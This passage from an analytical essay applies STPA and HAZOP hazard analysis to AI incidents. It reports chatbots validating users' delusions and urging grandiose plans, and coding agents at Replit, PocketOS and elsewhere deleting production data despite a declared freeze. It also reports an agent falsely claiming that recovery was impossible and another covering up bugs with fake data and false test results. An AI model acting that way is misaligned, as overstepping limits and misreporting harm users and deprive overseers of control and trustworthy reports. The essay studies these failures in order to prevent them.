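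An experiment with human participants supports part of the mechanism. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers, given 2-4-6 as a first example. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. If a participant guessed "each number increases by 2", the chatbot would offer another sequence that fitted both the guess and the rule, such as 8-10-12.

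Only 5.9 per cent of people who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw random even numbers. Over three rounds, confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 56.8 points with the random sequences. The ordinary chatbot's results were close to those of a version the researchers had told to confirm people's guesses. More people dropped out of the random group, but that can't explain much of such a large difference in confidence. The task took about five minutes and nobody had a personal stake in the answer, so the result may not apply to beliefs people care about.

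Another experiment is evidence against a strong or fast loop. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of a chatbot, ranging from "objective" to strongly sycophantic. Which version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions, although the objective one was more likely than the ordinary one to reduce their confidence. But each discussion had at most seven exchanges, and people have usually heard other views on a four-day week, whereas Irwin relied on ChatGPT to test his theory.

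Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In an experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), people who strongly believed a conspiracy theory talked to an AI about it, and their average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 points, compared with a drop of 1.4 points in a control group. A single reply tailored to the person also produced a large reduction. So a chatbot's replies can change beliefs, which makes it more plausible that its agreement strengthens them. But a belief that responds this readily to evidence is not a delusion in the clinical sense, so the result may not apply to somebody like Irwin.

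The evidence closest to the incidents comes from the chat logs of 19 people who had severe delusional episodes. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label each of 390,447 messages according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The chatbot's earlier delusional messages helped to predict the user's later ones, even after allowing for what the user had already written. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages multiplied the odds of a delusional message from the user by about 1.5.

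This fits the loop but doesn't prove that the chatbot caused anything, because a worsening illness could produce the same pattern. All 19 people had donated their logs to a study of chatbot harm, so the logs are weak evidence about ordinary users.

### Seven ratings in ten thousand

In the training loop, users reward agreement and the developer trains the next version on their ratings, which takes weeks or months instead of minutes. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the April update, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Thumbs-up ratings may not have been the only source of the problem. Four employees told The New York Times that OpenAI also used an automated tool to judge whether people liked their conversations, and that the tool sometimes counted a chatbot's expressions of emotional closeness as a success.

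Naveed and Fain's results support the first step in this loop. In a test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 per cent. But participants in the user studies rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. A developer who trained on those ratings would discourage accuracy. However, the sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, so users may penalise frankness more than they reward extra flattery.

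A developer can't fix this loop just by correcting the ratings. Suppose two versions each receive 10,000 ratings. The franker version gets 8,000 thumbs-ups. The more agreeable one gets 8,400, seven of them from users whose delusions it has just confirmed. If the developer found those seven and counted them as thumbs-downs, the agreeable version would still win by 8,393 to 8,000. The other numbers are invented, but seven in 10,000 is OpenAI's later estimate of the share of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Harm this rare barely changes an average, so the developer needs a separate test that can block a release by itself.

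### Unsafe agreement

The STPA below is a reconstruction for the weeks before the April release. The losses are death, injury and serious damage to a user's mental health. The hazard is a user becoming more certain of a dangerous false belief while relying on the chatbot to check it. "A user has a delusion" would not work as the hazard, because some people will already have delusions when they open the app and the developer can't prevent that.

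| Controller | Unsafe control action | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Agrees with a claim | The claim is false and the user is relying on the model to check it |
| Model | Does not suggest talking to somebody else | The user is becoming manic and asks whether they are unwell |
| Model | Keeps developing an idea for too long | The idea is false and the user has become more certain of it during the conversation |
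| Product interface | Adds a saved note to a new session | The note records a false belief as a fact |
| Product interface | Does not interrupt the session | The user has stayed up all night working on a false belief |
| Developer | Releases a version | It agrees with false claims more often than the version it replaces |
| Developer | Restores an earlier version | The earlier version has the same fault |

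An analyst could have written even the last row, which looks the most like hindsight, because withdrawing a version was already on the list of the developer's control actions and the analyst would have had to ask what would replace it.

The loss scenario for the first row involves the man with the physics theory. His process model of the chatbot is wrong because he thinks it agrees only when he is right. The chatbot's process model is also wrong because it comes from the text of the conversation, where the theory now looks like settled fact. Neither of them gets feedback from anyone who has checked the physics. Irwin did get outside feedback when his family questioned his theory at dinner, but he answered that he had run everything by ChatGPT.

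In the scenario for the release decision, the developer relies on ratings, which are weak feedback. The developer's process model therefore wrongly represents a more sycophantic version as better, and an A/B test based on ratings reinforces the mistake. An analyst could have written this scenario before April 2025, because researchers had already published evidence that human ratings favour agreement.

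The reconstruction also missed the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. In Mehta and colleagues' analysis, this effect was stronger than the chatbot's effect on the user, and it lasted longer. Earlier delusional messages from the chatbot roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. Chatbots normally receive the whole conversation as input, including their own replies, but the control structure used here lists only the user's messages, saved notes and the output of commands as the model's feedback. An analyst working from it would have examined how the user misleads the model, but might have overlooked the effect of the model's own replies.

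This omission affects the test a developer would write. Mehta and colleagues recommend checking whether a chatbot can recover after it has endorsed a delusion. A test that always starts with a clean conversation would not show whether it can.

### Agreement and three guide words

A HAZOP team would apply its guide words to agreement as a parameter of the model's reply. This worksheet is also a reconstruction:

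| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVERSE agreement: model contradicts the user | Developer overcorrects for flattery | User with a delusion stops listening, or a user who is right gives up a true belief | Have clinicians write examples of good replies |
| MORE agreement: model agrees beyond the evidence | Training rewards approval | User becomes surer of a false belief | Test replies to matched true and false claims |
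| AS WELL AS agreement: model agrees and adds something | Training rewards enthusiasm | User gains a grander belief, or a plan to act on it | Test whether replies add claims that the user did not make |

REVERSE is useful because it leads the team to examine the obvious fix, which is to have the chatbot contradict the user. Mehta and colleagues cite clinical work which found that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. A team that found only "MORE agreement" might have demanded a blunter model and left deluded users no better off.

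AS WELL AS produces the most surprising row. Moore and colleagues' study of the same 19 users, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), describes chatbots that rephrased a user's idea, extended it, and then told the user it had enormous implications. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 per cent of their messages. In Irwin's case, ChatGPT agreed with the theory and then urged him to publish it.

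The same guide word, AS WELL AS, applies to the link that carries ratings from users to the developer. Ratings are meant to show which replies served users well, but they also reflect users' pleasure at hearing that they are right, much as liquid in a pipe can carry an impurity. A HAZOP team would have a fair chance of finding this problem, because finding it requires no knowledge of mental illness.

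### Scores for the two loops

For the conversation loop, STPA reaches level 2 quite reliably, since "agrees with a false claim" is an obvious entry for any question-answering system. Level 3 requires somebody to see that repeated agreement makes people more certain. The idea was in print by 2023, when Østergaard described it for psychosis, and an analyst could also have inferred it from the example of a boss surrounded by flatterers. Level 4 is less likely because it would need a test with long simulated conversations, and a team that didn't have delusions in mind would probably have tested single questions. HAZOP reaches the same levels if the team lists agreement as a parameter.

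The training loop scores higher. An analyst could set a limit on how often a new version may agree with false claims, and test it with pairs of questions that differ only in what the user says they believe. Such tests already existed, including one that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, developed in 2022. HH would very probably have failed, given how quickly ordinary users noticed the problem. This is a level 4 finding for STPA. HAZOP reaches level 3 through the contaminated rating, and level 4 if the team follows it with the same test.

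The limit has to be fixed in advance. If the rule had only required HH to be no worse than GG, a version slightly better than GG would have passed and could still have told Irwin he was ascending.

A team could therefore have stopped HH without thinking of delusions. This is only modest evidence in favour of the methods, because OpenAI's own testers noticed the problem without them. An analyst would have helped mainly by explaining to the managers why the A/B test couldn't settle the argument. As with dependence, the reconstructions give no meaningful count of false alarms.

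### "False information" and the missing psychiatrist

A sceptic could say that engineers would have written "the model gives false information" in the hazard list and looked no further. The research of the time would have encouraged this. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, argue that safety work has concentrated on problems such as misinformation, bias and physical harm, and has mostly neglected harm that works through people's emotions.

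An entry about false information would have given some protection, because it would have covered ChatGPT's statements that Irwin's theory was sound and that he was well. It would not have covered flattery or encouragement, which can't always be judged true or false.

The 2026 research shows that a requirement to be accurate would have left part of the hazard in place. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a sycophantic chatbot that could choose which facts to report but could not make any up. Fewer users became certain of the false claim, but the number still rose with the level of sycophancy. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Once users had been warned, the truthful chatbot misled them more often than the one that made things up, perhaps because its bias was harder to detect. In Batista and Griffiths's number game, too,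 a chatbot could keep people from finding the rule by showing them only sequences that followed it.

The sceptic is right that "false information" is too narrow, but a team might not have needed a psychiatrist to see that. Chandra's simulated users are perfectly rational, and Batista and Griffiths recruited ordinary members of the public. An engineer who thought about a bad investment or a quack cure could have worked out that a model that always agrees will make mistaken people more confident. A requirement to prevent that would have protected people with delusions too.

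A psychiatrist would have improved the analysis in other ways. Experts told OpenAI's safety team that lack of sleep often accompanies mania. Until then, according to The New York Times, OpenAI's models might congratulate someone who claimed never to need sleep. An engineer would probably have seen nothing wrong with that reply. Moore and colleagues had a psychiatrist on their team and consulted clinical questionnaires when they developed their 28 categories of message. A layperson could recognise most of the sycophantic behaviour on the list, though.

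Having a psychiatrist on staff is not enough, either. OpenAI hired one full time to work on safety in March 2025, a month before it released HH, but neither OpenAI nor The New York Times mentions anyone asking the psychiatrist about the update. In STPA terms, the company had the knowledge but no channel for getting it to the people who approved releases.

### New release checks

In its second account, OpenAI promised several changes:

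- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process.
- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when the A/B test looked good.
- Testers' impressions would carry more weight in the decision.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

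These changes correspond well to the gaps in the control structure. The sycophancy tests give the developer feedback that doesn't depend on users' approval, and under the blocking rule that feedback can block a release. The published account doesn't include a pass mark or identify who can stop a release, so outsiders can't tell how strict the rule is.

OpenAI's earlier promise to give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction" is less convincing, because a man who wrongly believes he has rewritten physics may be satisfied for months.

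OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians and developed tests for harmful validation. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the two models found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said that it still could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, which is where the conversation loop causes harm. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable.

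Some users found GPT-5 cold and complained that they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

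## Would they have found data loss caused by agents?

A deleted database is a much clearer harm than a lost friendship or a strengthened delusion, because somebody needed the data and a command removed it at a particular moment. This makes it easier to decide what a hazard analysis should have contained. In the best-known case, though, nobody outside the company seems to know which command deleted the data.

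### Jason Lemkin's code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with Replit. Replit's agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests, so people who can't program can use it. The app's database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, under which the agent was to change nothing without his permission. The rule was in an instruction file for the agent, and Lemkin repeated it in conversation. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the whole database anyway. SaaStr counts eleven all-caps warnings about the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) seems to connect those warnings with a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

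80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's explanation. The agent said that the database had appeared empty, and that it had "panicked" and run `npm run db:push`. This command compares the database's structure with the one described in the app's code, then changes the database to match. The agent said it had thought the command was safe because Drizzle, the tool that carries it out, had reported "No changes detected".

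This explanation doesn't account for the loss. The database already looked empty before the command ran, and a command that found nothing to change should have deleted nothing, so an earlier command may have been responsible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which holds an app's live data. There is little doubt that the agent caused the loss, but it is unclear how.

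The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. By the next day he had found that Replit's rollback feature worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit had written in its quick-start guide that a rollback reversed database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback.

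The design fault was that Replit's apps used a single database for development and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised. On 20 July Masad announced that Replit had begun to separate the two automatically and was working on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. The same day, Lemkin reported that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. When the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit flags database changes that could remove data and waits for approval before applying them.

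### Four more losses

In the same month, a product manager called Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs commands on the user's computer, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*. A report in the database gives Gupta's explanation: when the destination doesn't exist, the Windows move command renames the file instead of moving it, so the agent gave every file the same new name, and each one overwrote the one before until only the last was left.

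The best-documented case of 2026 involved PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. On 24 April a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It had a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm's cloud provider. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the agent assumed the deletion would affect only staging. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the agent deleted them all with a single call.

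The newest usable backup was three months old. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, spent hours helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental firms couldn't find records for people arriving to pick up their cars. These reports rely mainly on Crane's account, and some appeared within days of the loss, so the final loss may have been smaller.

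Two other cases are reported in less detail. Antipov's Russian-language *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one in July 2026 and that backups saved only part of the data. In the other case, described in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Claude Code allegedly deleted the files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder elsewhere on the computer, so a command that empties one folder can delete files outside it.

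### Unsafe deletion

The STPA below is reconstructed for a coding agent with database access, as its operator might have described the product in early 2025. The possible losses are data that somebody needs and the business that depends on it. The hazards are "needed data is missing from the live system" and "no usable copy of the live data exists elsewhere". The second can exist for months before an agent does anything, as it did at PocketOS. "The agent deletes data" isn't a hazard, because users often ask for that.

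The agent has four main control actions on the data: write, delete, migrate (change the database's structure) and restore. For "delete", STPA's four types of unsafe control action give these rows:

| How the command goes wrong | Context | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does not delete | User has asked it to remove private data from a public page | The data stays exposed |
| Agent deletes | The data is live, and the user has allowed changes only to test data | Customers' records disappear |
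| Agent deletes | The user has declared a freeze | Data disappears when nobody expects a change |
| Agent deletes | The only backup is on the same volume | The data and the backup disappear together |
| Agent deletes too early | Nobody has checked that the new copy is complete | Records missing from the copy are lost |
| Agent deletes too late | New customers have signed up since the user asked for the table to be emptied | Their records disappear too |
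| Agent stops too soon | It has removed some customers but not their bookings | The app shows bookings that belong to nobody |
| Agent continues too long | It has gone beyond the folder that the user named | Unrelated files disappear |

An analyst could fill in this table in an afternoon without knowing about any of the incidents. The first row also shows why the operator can't just forbid deletion.

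The table has a weakness. Gupta's agent lost his files with a move command, and the only command Lemkin's agent named in its explanation was a migration. A team that examined only commands named "delete" would have considered neither. A "restore" command can also destroy data, because restoring last night's backup at five in the afternoon erases everything customers entered that day. The analyst should therefore define deletion as any command after which some data no longer exists.

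### From a wrong environment to a false report

The loss scenarios have four main elements, one of which is a process model with the wrong environment. At PocketOS, the agent's process model held "staging only" when the volume also contained live data. People can make the same mistake. In a thread on Replit's forum, *Development Database?*, a user noticed that Replit had labeled a database of real customers' data "Development Database". Replit's documentation also warns that a setting with the value "production" in the user's workspace doesn't mean that the workspace uses the production database. An agent that relies on names can easily form a false process model.

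Another factor was that Lemkin's freeze existed only as a text instruction to the model, which usually follows such instructions but sometimes doesn't. The database accepted any command that came with a valid password, and the agent had one. In a chemical plant, the equivalent would be hanging a "do not open" sign on a valve without locking it. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* makes the same criticism of PocketOS's setup, where security rules in prompts could not be enforced.

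The third factor is the lack of a confirmation step. Railway's system deleted the volume after a single call, so Crane had no chance to stop it.

The last is false feedback, a weakness already visible in the chatbot control structure. Lemkin believed the agent when it said recovery was impossible. He later told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged it had he known what he knew by then.

These factors can combine in one scenario. Suppose a user tells an agent on Friday to change nothing until Monday. On Saturday the agent checks the database with a faulty query, which returns no records. Its process model now describes the database as an empty test database, so it rebuilds the tables. The database accepts the command without requiring anyone to confirm it. The agent then wrongly reports that the old records are unrecoverable, and the user spends Sunday retyping records that could have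 been restored with one click.

### The wrong target and too much scope

HAZOP's nodes included the link that carries commands from the model to the files, with the intent "make the change that the user asked for and no other". Two guide words go a long way here. This worksheet is also a reconstruction:

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTHER THAN the intended target: wrong database | Development and live versions share a database | Live records disappear | Give each its own database and password |
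| OTHER THAN the intended target: destination does not exist | The command to create a folder failed | Files overwrite one another | Check that the folder exists before moving anything |
| MORE scope: command reaches other folders | The folder contains a junction | Files elsewhere disappear | List every affected file first, and don't follow junctions |
| MORE scope: command removes backups too | Backups share a volume with the data | Nothing is left to restore | Keep backups in a separate account |

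To fill in the causes, someone on the team has to know technical details such as what a junction is and what the Windows move command does when the folder is missing. Software teams usually have such people, but few have anyone who understands how delusions develop.

### Requirements and tests

The scenarios lead to requirements that an engineer could test before release:

| Requirement | Test that the product must pass |
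|---|---|
| Development and live data are in separate databases | An agent in a development session tries to change live data, and the database refuses |
| The agent has only the permissions that its task needs (*least privilege*) | A tester uses the agent's credentials to try to delete a storage volume, and the provider refuses |
| A freeze removes the agent's permission to write | The user declares a freeze and then asks for a change, and the database refuses |
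| Backups are out of the agent's reach, and staff practise restoring them | Staff delete a copy of the live database and restore it within an hour |
| A person confirms any irreversible action, and the platform enforces this | The agent sends a deletion without approval, and the platform holds it |
| The user can see the state of the data without asking the agent | The agent reports that no backup exists, while the screen shows the real list of backups |

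Most of these requirements are old. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described least privilege as a principle of computer security in 1975. Well-run software companies normally kept test systems away from live data and practised recovering from backups long before anyone used AI agents. In another Replit forum thread, *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, someone replied that developers should ideally have separate databases, but that Replit didn't directly allow it. The thread has no clear date, but the reply describes the product before Replit separated the databases.

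The last requirement is less familiar because ordinary software reports errors in messages that programmers wrote in advance, rather than composing a convincing explanation of why the user can't recover the data. An STPA analyst would have had good reason to add this requirement, because the diagram shows the user with only one source of information.

### A level 4 finding that a checklist could match

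Both methods reach level 4 on the four-level scale for the Replit deletion. The table lists the unsafe control action and its context, the shared database is the mechanism, and the product would have failed the first test above. PocketOS would have failed the tests of permissions, confirmation and backups. For Gupta's files, a tester could make the folder command fail and see whether the agent carries on.

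This reconstruction is less vulnerable to hindsight than the earlier ones because its rows follow from four actions and a few plain facts about the data. There had also been a warning in 2024, when an agent made unintended changes to a user's machine and left it unusable (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). Still, the tables include rows chosen with the incidents in mind, so a count of false alarms would mean little here too.

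The methods may not deserve much credit. An experienced database administrator would probably have objected to a shared database within minutes, without guide words or diagrams. OWASP had also warned about excessive agency. This case therefore best supports the view that companies knew about the hazards and didn't act on them. Replit was able to start rolling out separate databases over a weekend, which suggests that its engineers already understood the remedy. PocketOS lost its data nine months after the international press covered the Replit incident.

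A hazard analysis might still have helped by forcing a decision. A failed test with a manager's name beside it is harder to ignore than a plan to separate the databases some day. In Google's quota outage, engineers also had a safeguard in mind, but nobody had made sure it would work.

### Why a database is easier to protect

The methods do better here than with dependence or delusions, partly because the design intent is clear. Lemkin wanted no changes, but the agent deleted data, and judging whether that harmed him doesn't require a clinician. The harm is also immediately visible, so the user can complain.

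The more important difference is that something other than the model can enforce the limit. A database can reject a command without judging what the model meant or what the user was feeling. By contrast, any system that blocks a chatbot from agreeing with a user in harmful ways has to interpret the conversation, and it may do so as badly as the chatbot did.

That advantage is largest when the agent has a fixed menu of commands, as the earlier comparison with open-ended replies assumed. Many coding agents instead have a *shell*, a program that runs any command they type. If the operator blocks the delete command, the agent can write a short program that removes the same files. Restricting what the agent can access is safer than blocking individual commands.

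Even this can fail if credentials are left where the agent can find them. The token the agent used at PocketOS was meant for a limited function but gave broad control over the company's infrastructure. An analyst who drew only the permissions the company meant to grant would have missed that path, so the control structure has to include every password and token the agent could find.

Development and production also can't be fully separated, because changes made in development are useful only if they reach the live app. Replit warns in its documentation that if a user renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when publishing, the data in that column disappears. The agent can no longer delete live data directly, but it can propose a change that does so once the user approves. Users who take the time can first try the change on a temporary copy of production, which is a sensible safeguard.

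### Approving every request

Confirmation works only if the user reads the request. Suppose an agent asks for permission 300 times a day, and one request in 3,000 would destroy live data. The user would see a dangerous request about once every ten working days, and by then would probably click "yes" without reading it. If the platform asked only about irreversible actions, perhaps three a day, the dangerous request would be one in 30.

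Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code lets users decide which actions need permission, and that some coders let it do more without asking, partly to save time. In STPA terms, these coders have removed a control that the operator was relying on.

The wording of the approval request also matters. Asking a product manager to approve `npm run db:push` gives him almost nothing to base a decision on. He could make a reasonable decision if the message said "This will delete 1,206 live records, and there is no other copy." The platform should get those facts from the database, not the agent, because an agent with a false process model would repeat its mistake in the request.

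Misreporting by agents is harder to prevent. Before the deletion, Lemkin complained that Replit's agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and false test results. A database full of invented people might seem intact to someone who only checked that it wasn't empty. According to SaaStr, Replit has since given the agent access to its documentation. This should reduce errors about how rollback works, but it doesn't give the user an independent account of what the agent has done.

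### What investigators can't see

Much of the public evidence in these cases comes from asking the agent what it did. Lemkin, Gupta and Crane all received dramatic confessions, which newspapers often quoted. But a model asked to explain a disaster produces a plausible explanation from the text it has, as ChatGPT did for Jacob Irwin's mother, so a statement like "I panicked" is not evidence about what happened inside the model.

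Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors include training and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent has. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. Ezell and colleagues use this term to describe behaviour, without claiming that agents think like people. To tell these causes apart, investigators need logs of everything the agent received and did, documentation of the system, and details of the tools, including their state before and after the incident.

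Applied to the Replit case, their list shows how much is missing:

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Which command emptied the database? | Timed log of every command, and the contents of the database before and after | The agent's later explanation |
| Did the agent have the freeze instruction when it acted? | The complete text sent to the model at that step | Lemkin's posts and the agent's admission |
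| Did it know that the data was live? | Connection settings, and any reasoning that the model wrote down | SaaStr's statement that there was one shared database |
| Why did it say that recovery was impossible? | The tools and documentation available to it | SaaStr's statement that it lacked the documentation |

The agent's written reasoning would help answer the second and third questions, but Ezell and colleagues note that it doesn't always match the reasoning that produced the action.

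Public incident databases can't fill these gaps because they depend on news reports and voluntary submissions. They can also introduce errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a record with AI-generated text, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin had reported that the rollback worked. Anyone who used that record to estimate how often agents cause irreversible losses would wrongly include this case.

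Logs would be better evidence, but they may not be kept for long. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI kept nothing. They recommend that companies store complete logs for an initial period, extend that period when an incident needs investigation, and limit access to protect users' privacy. With a log of Lemkin's session, an investigator could probably tell within minutes whether `db:push` deleted anything. According to NDTV, Masad promised a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened, but Replit does not appear to have published one.
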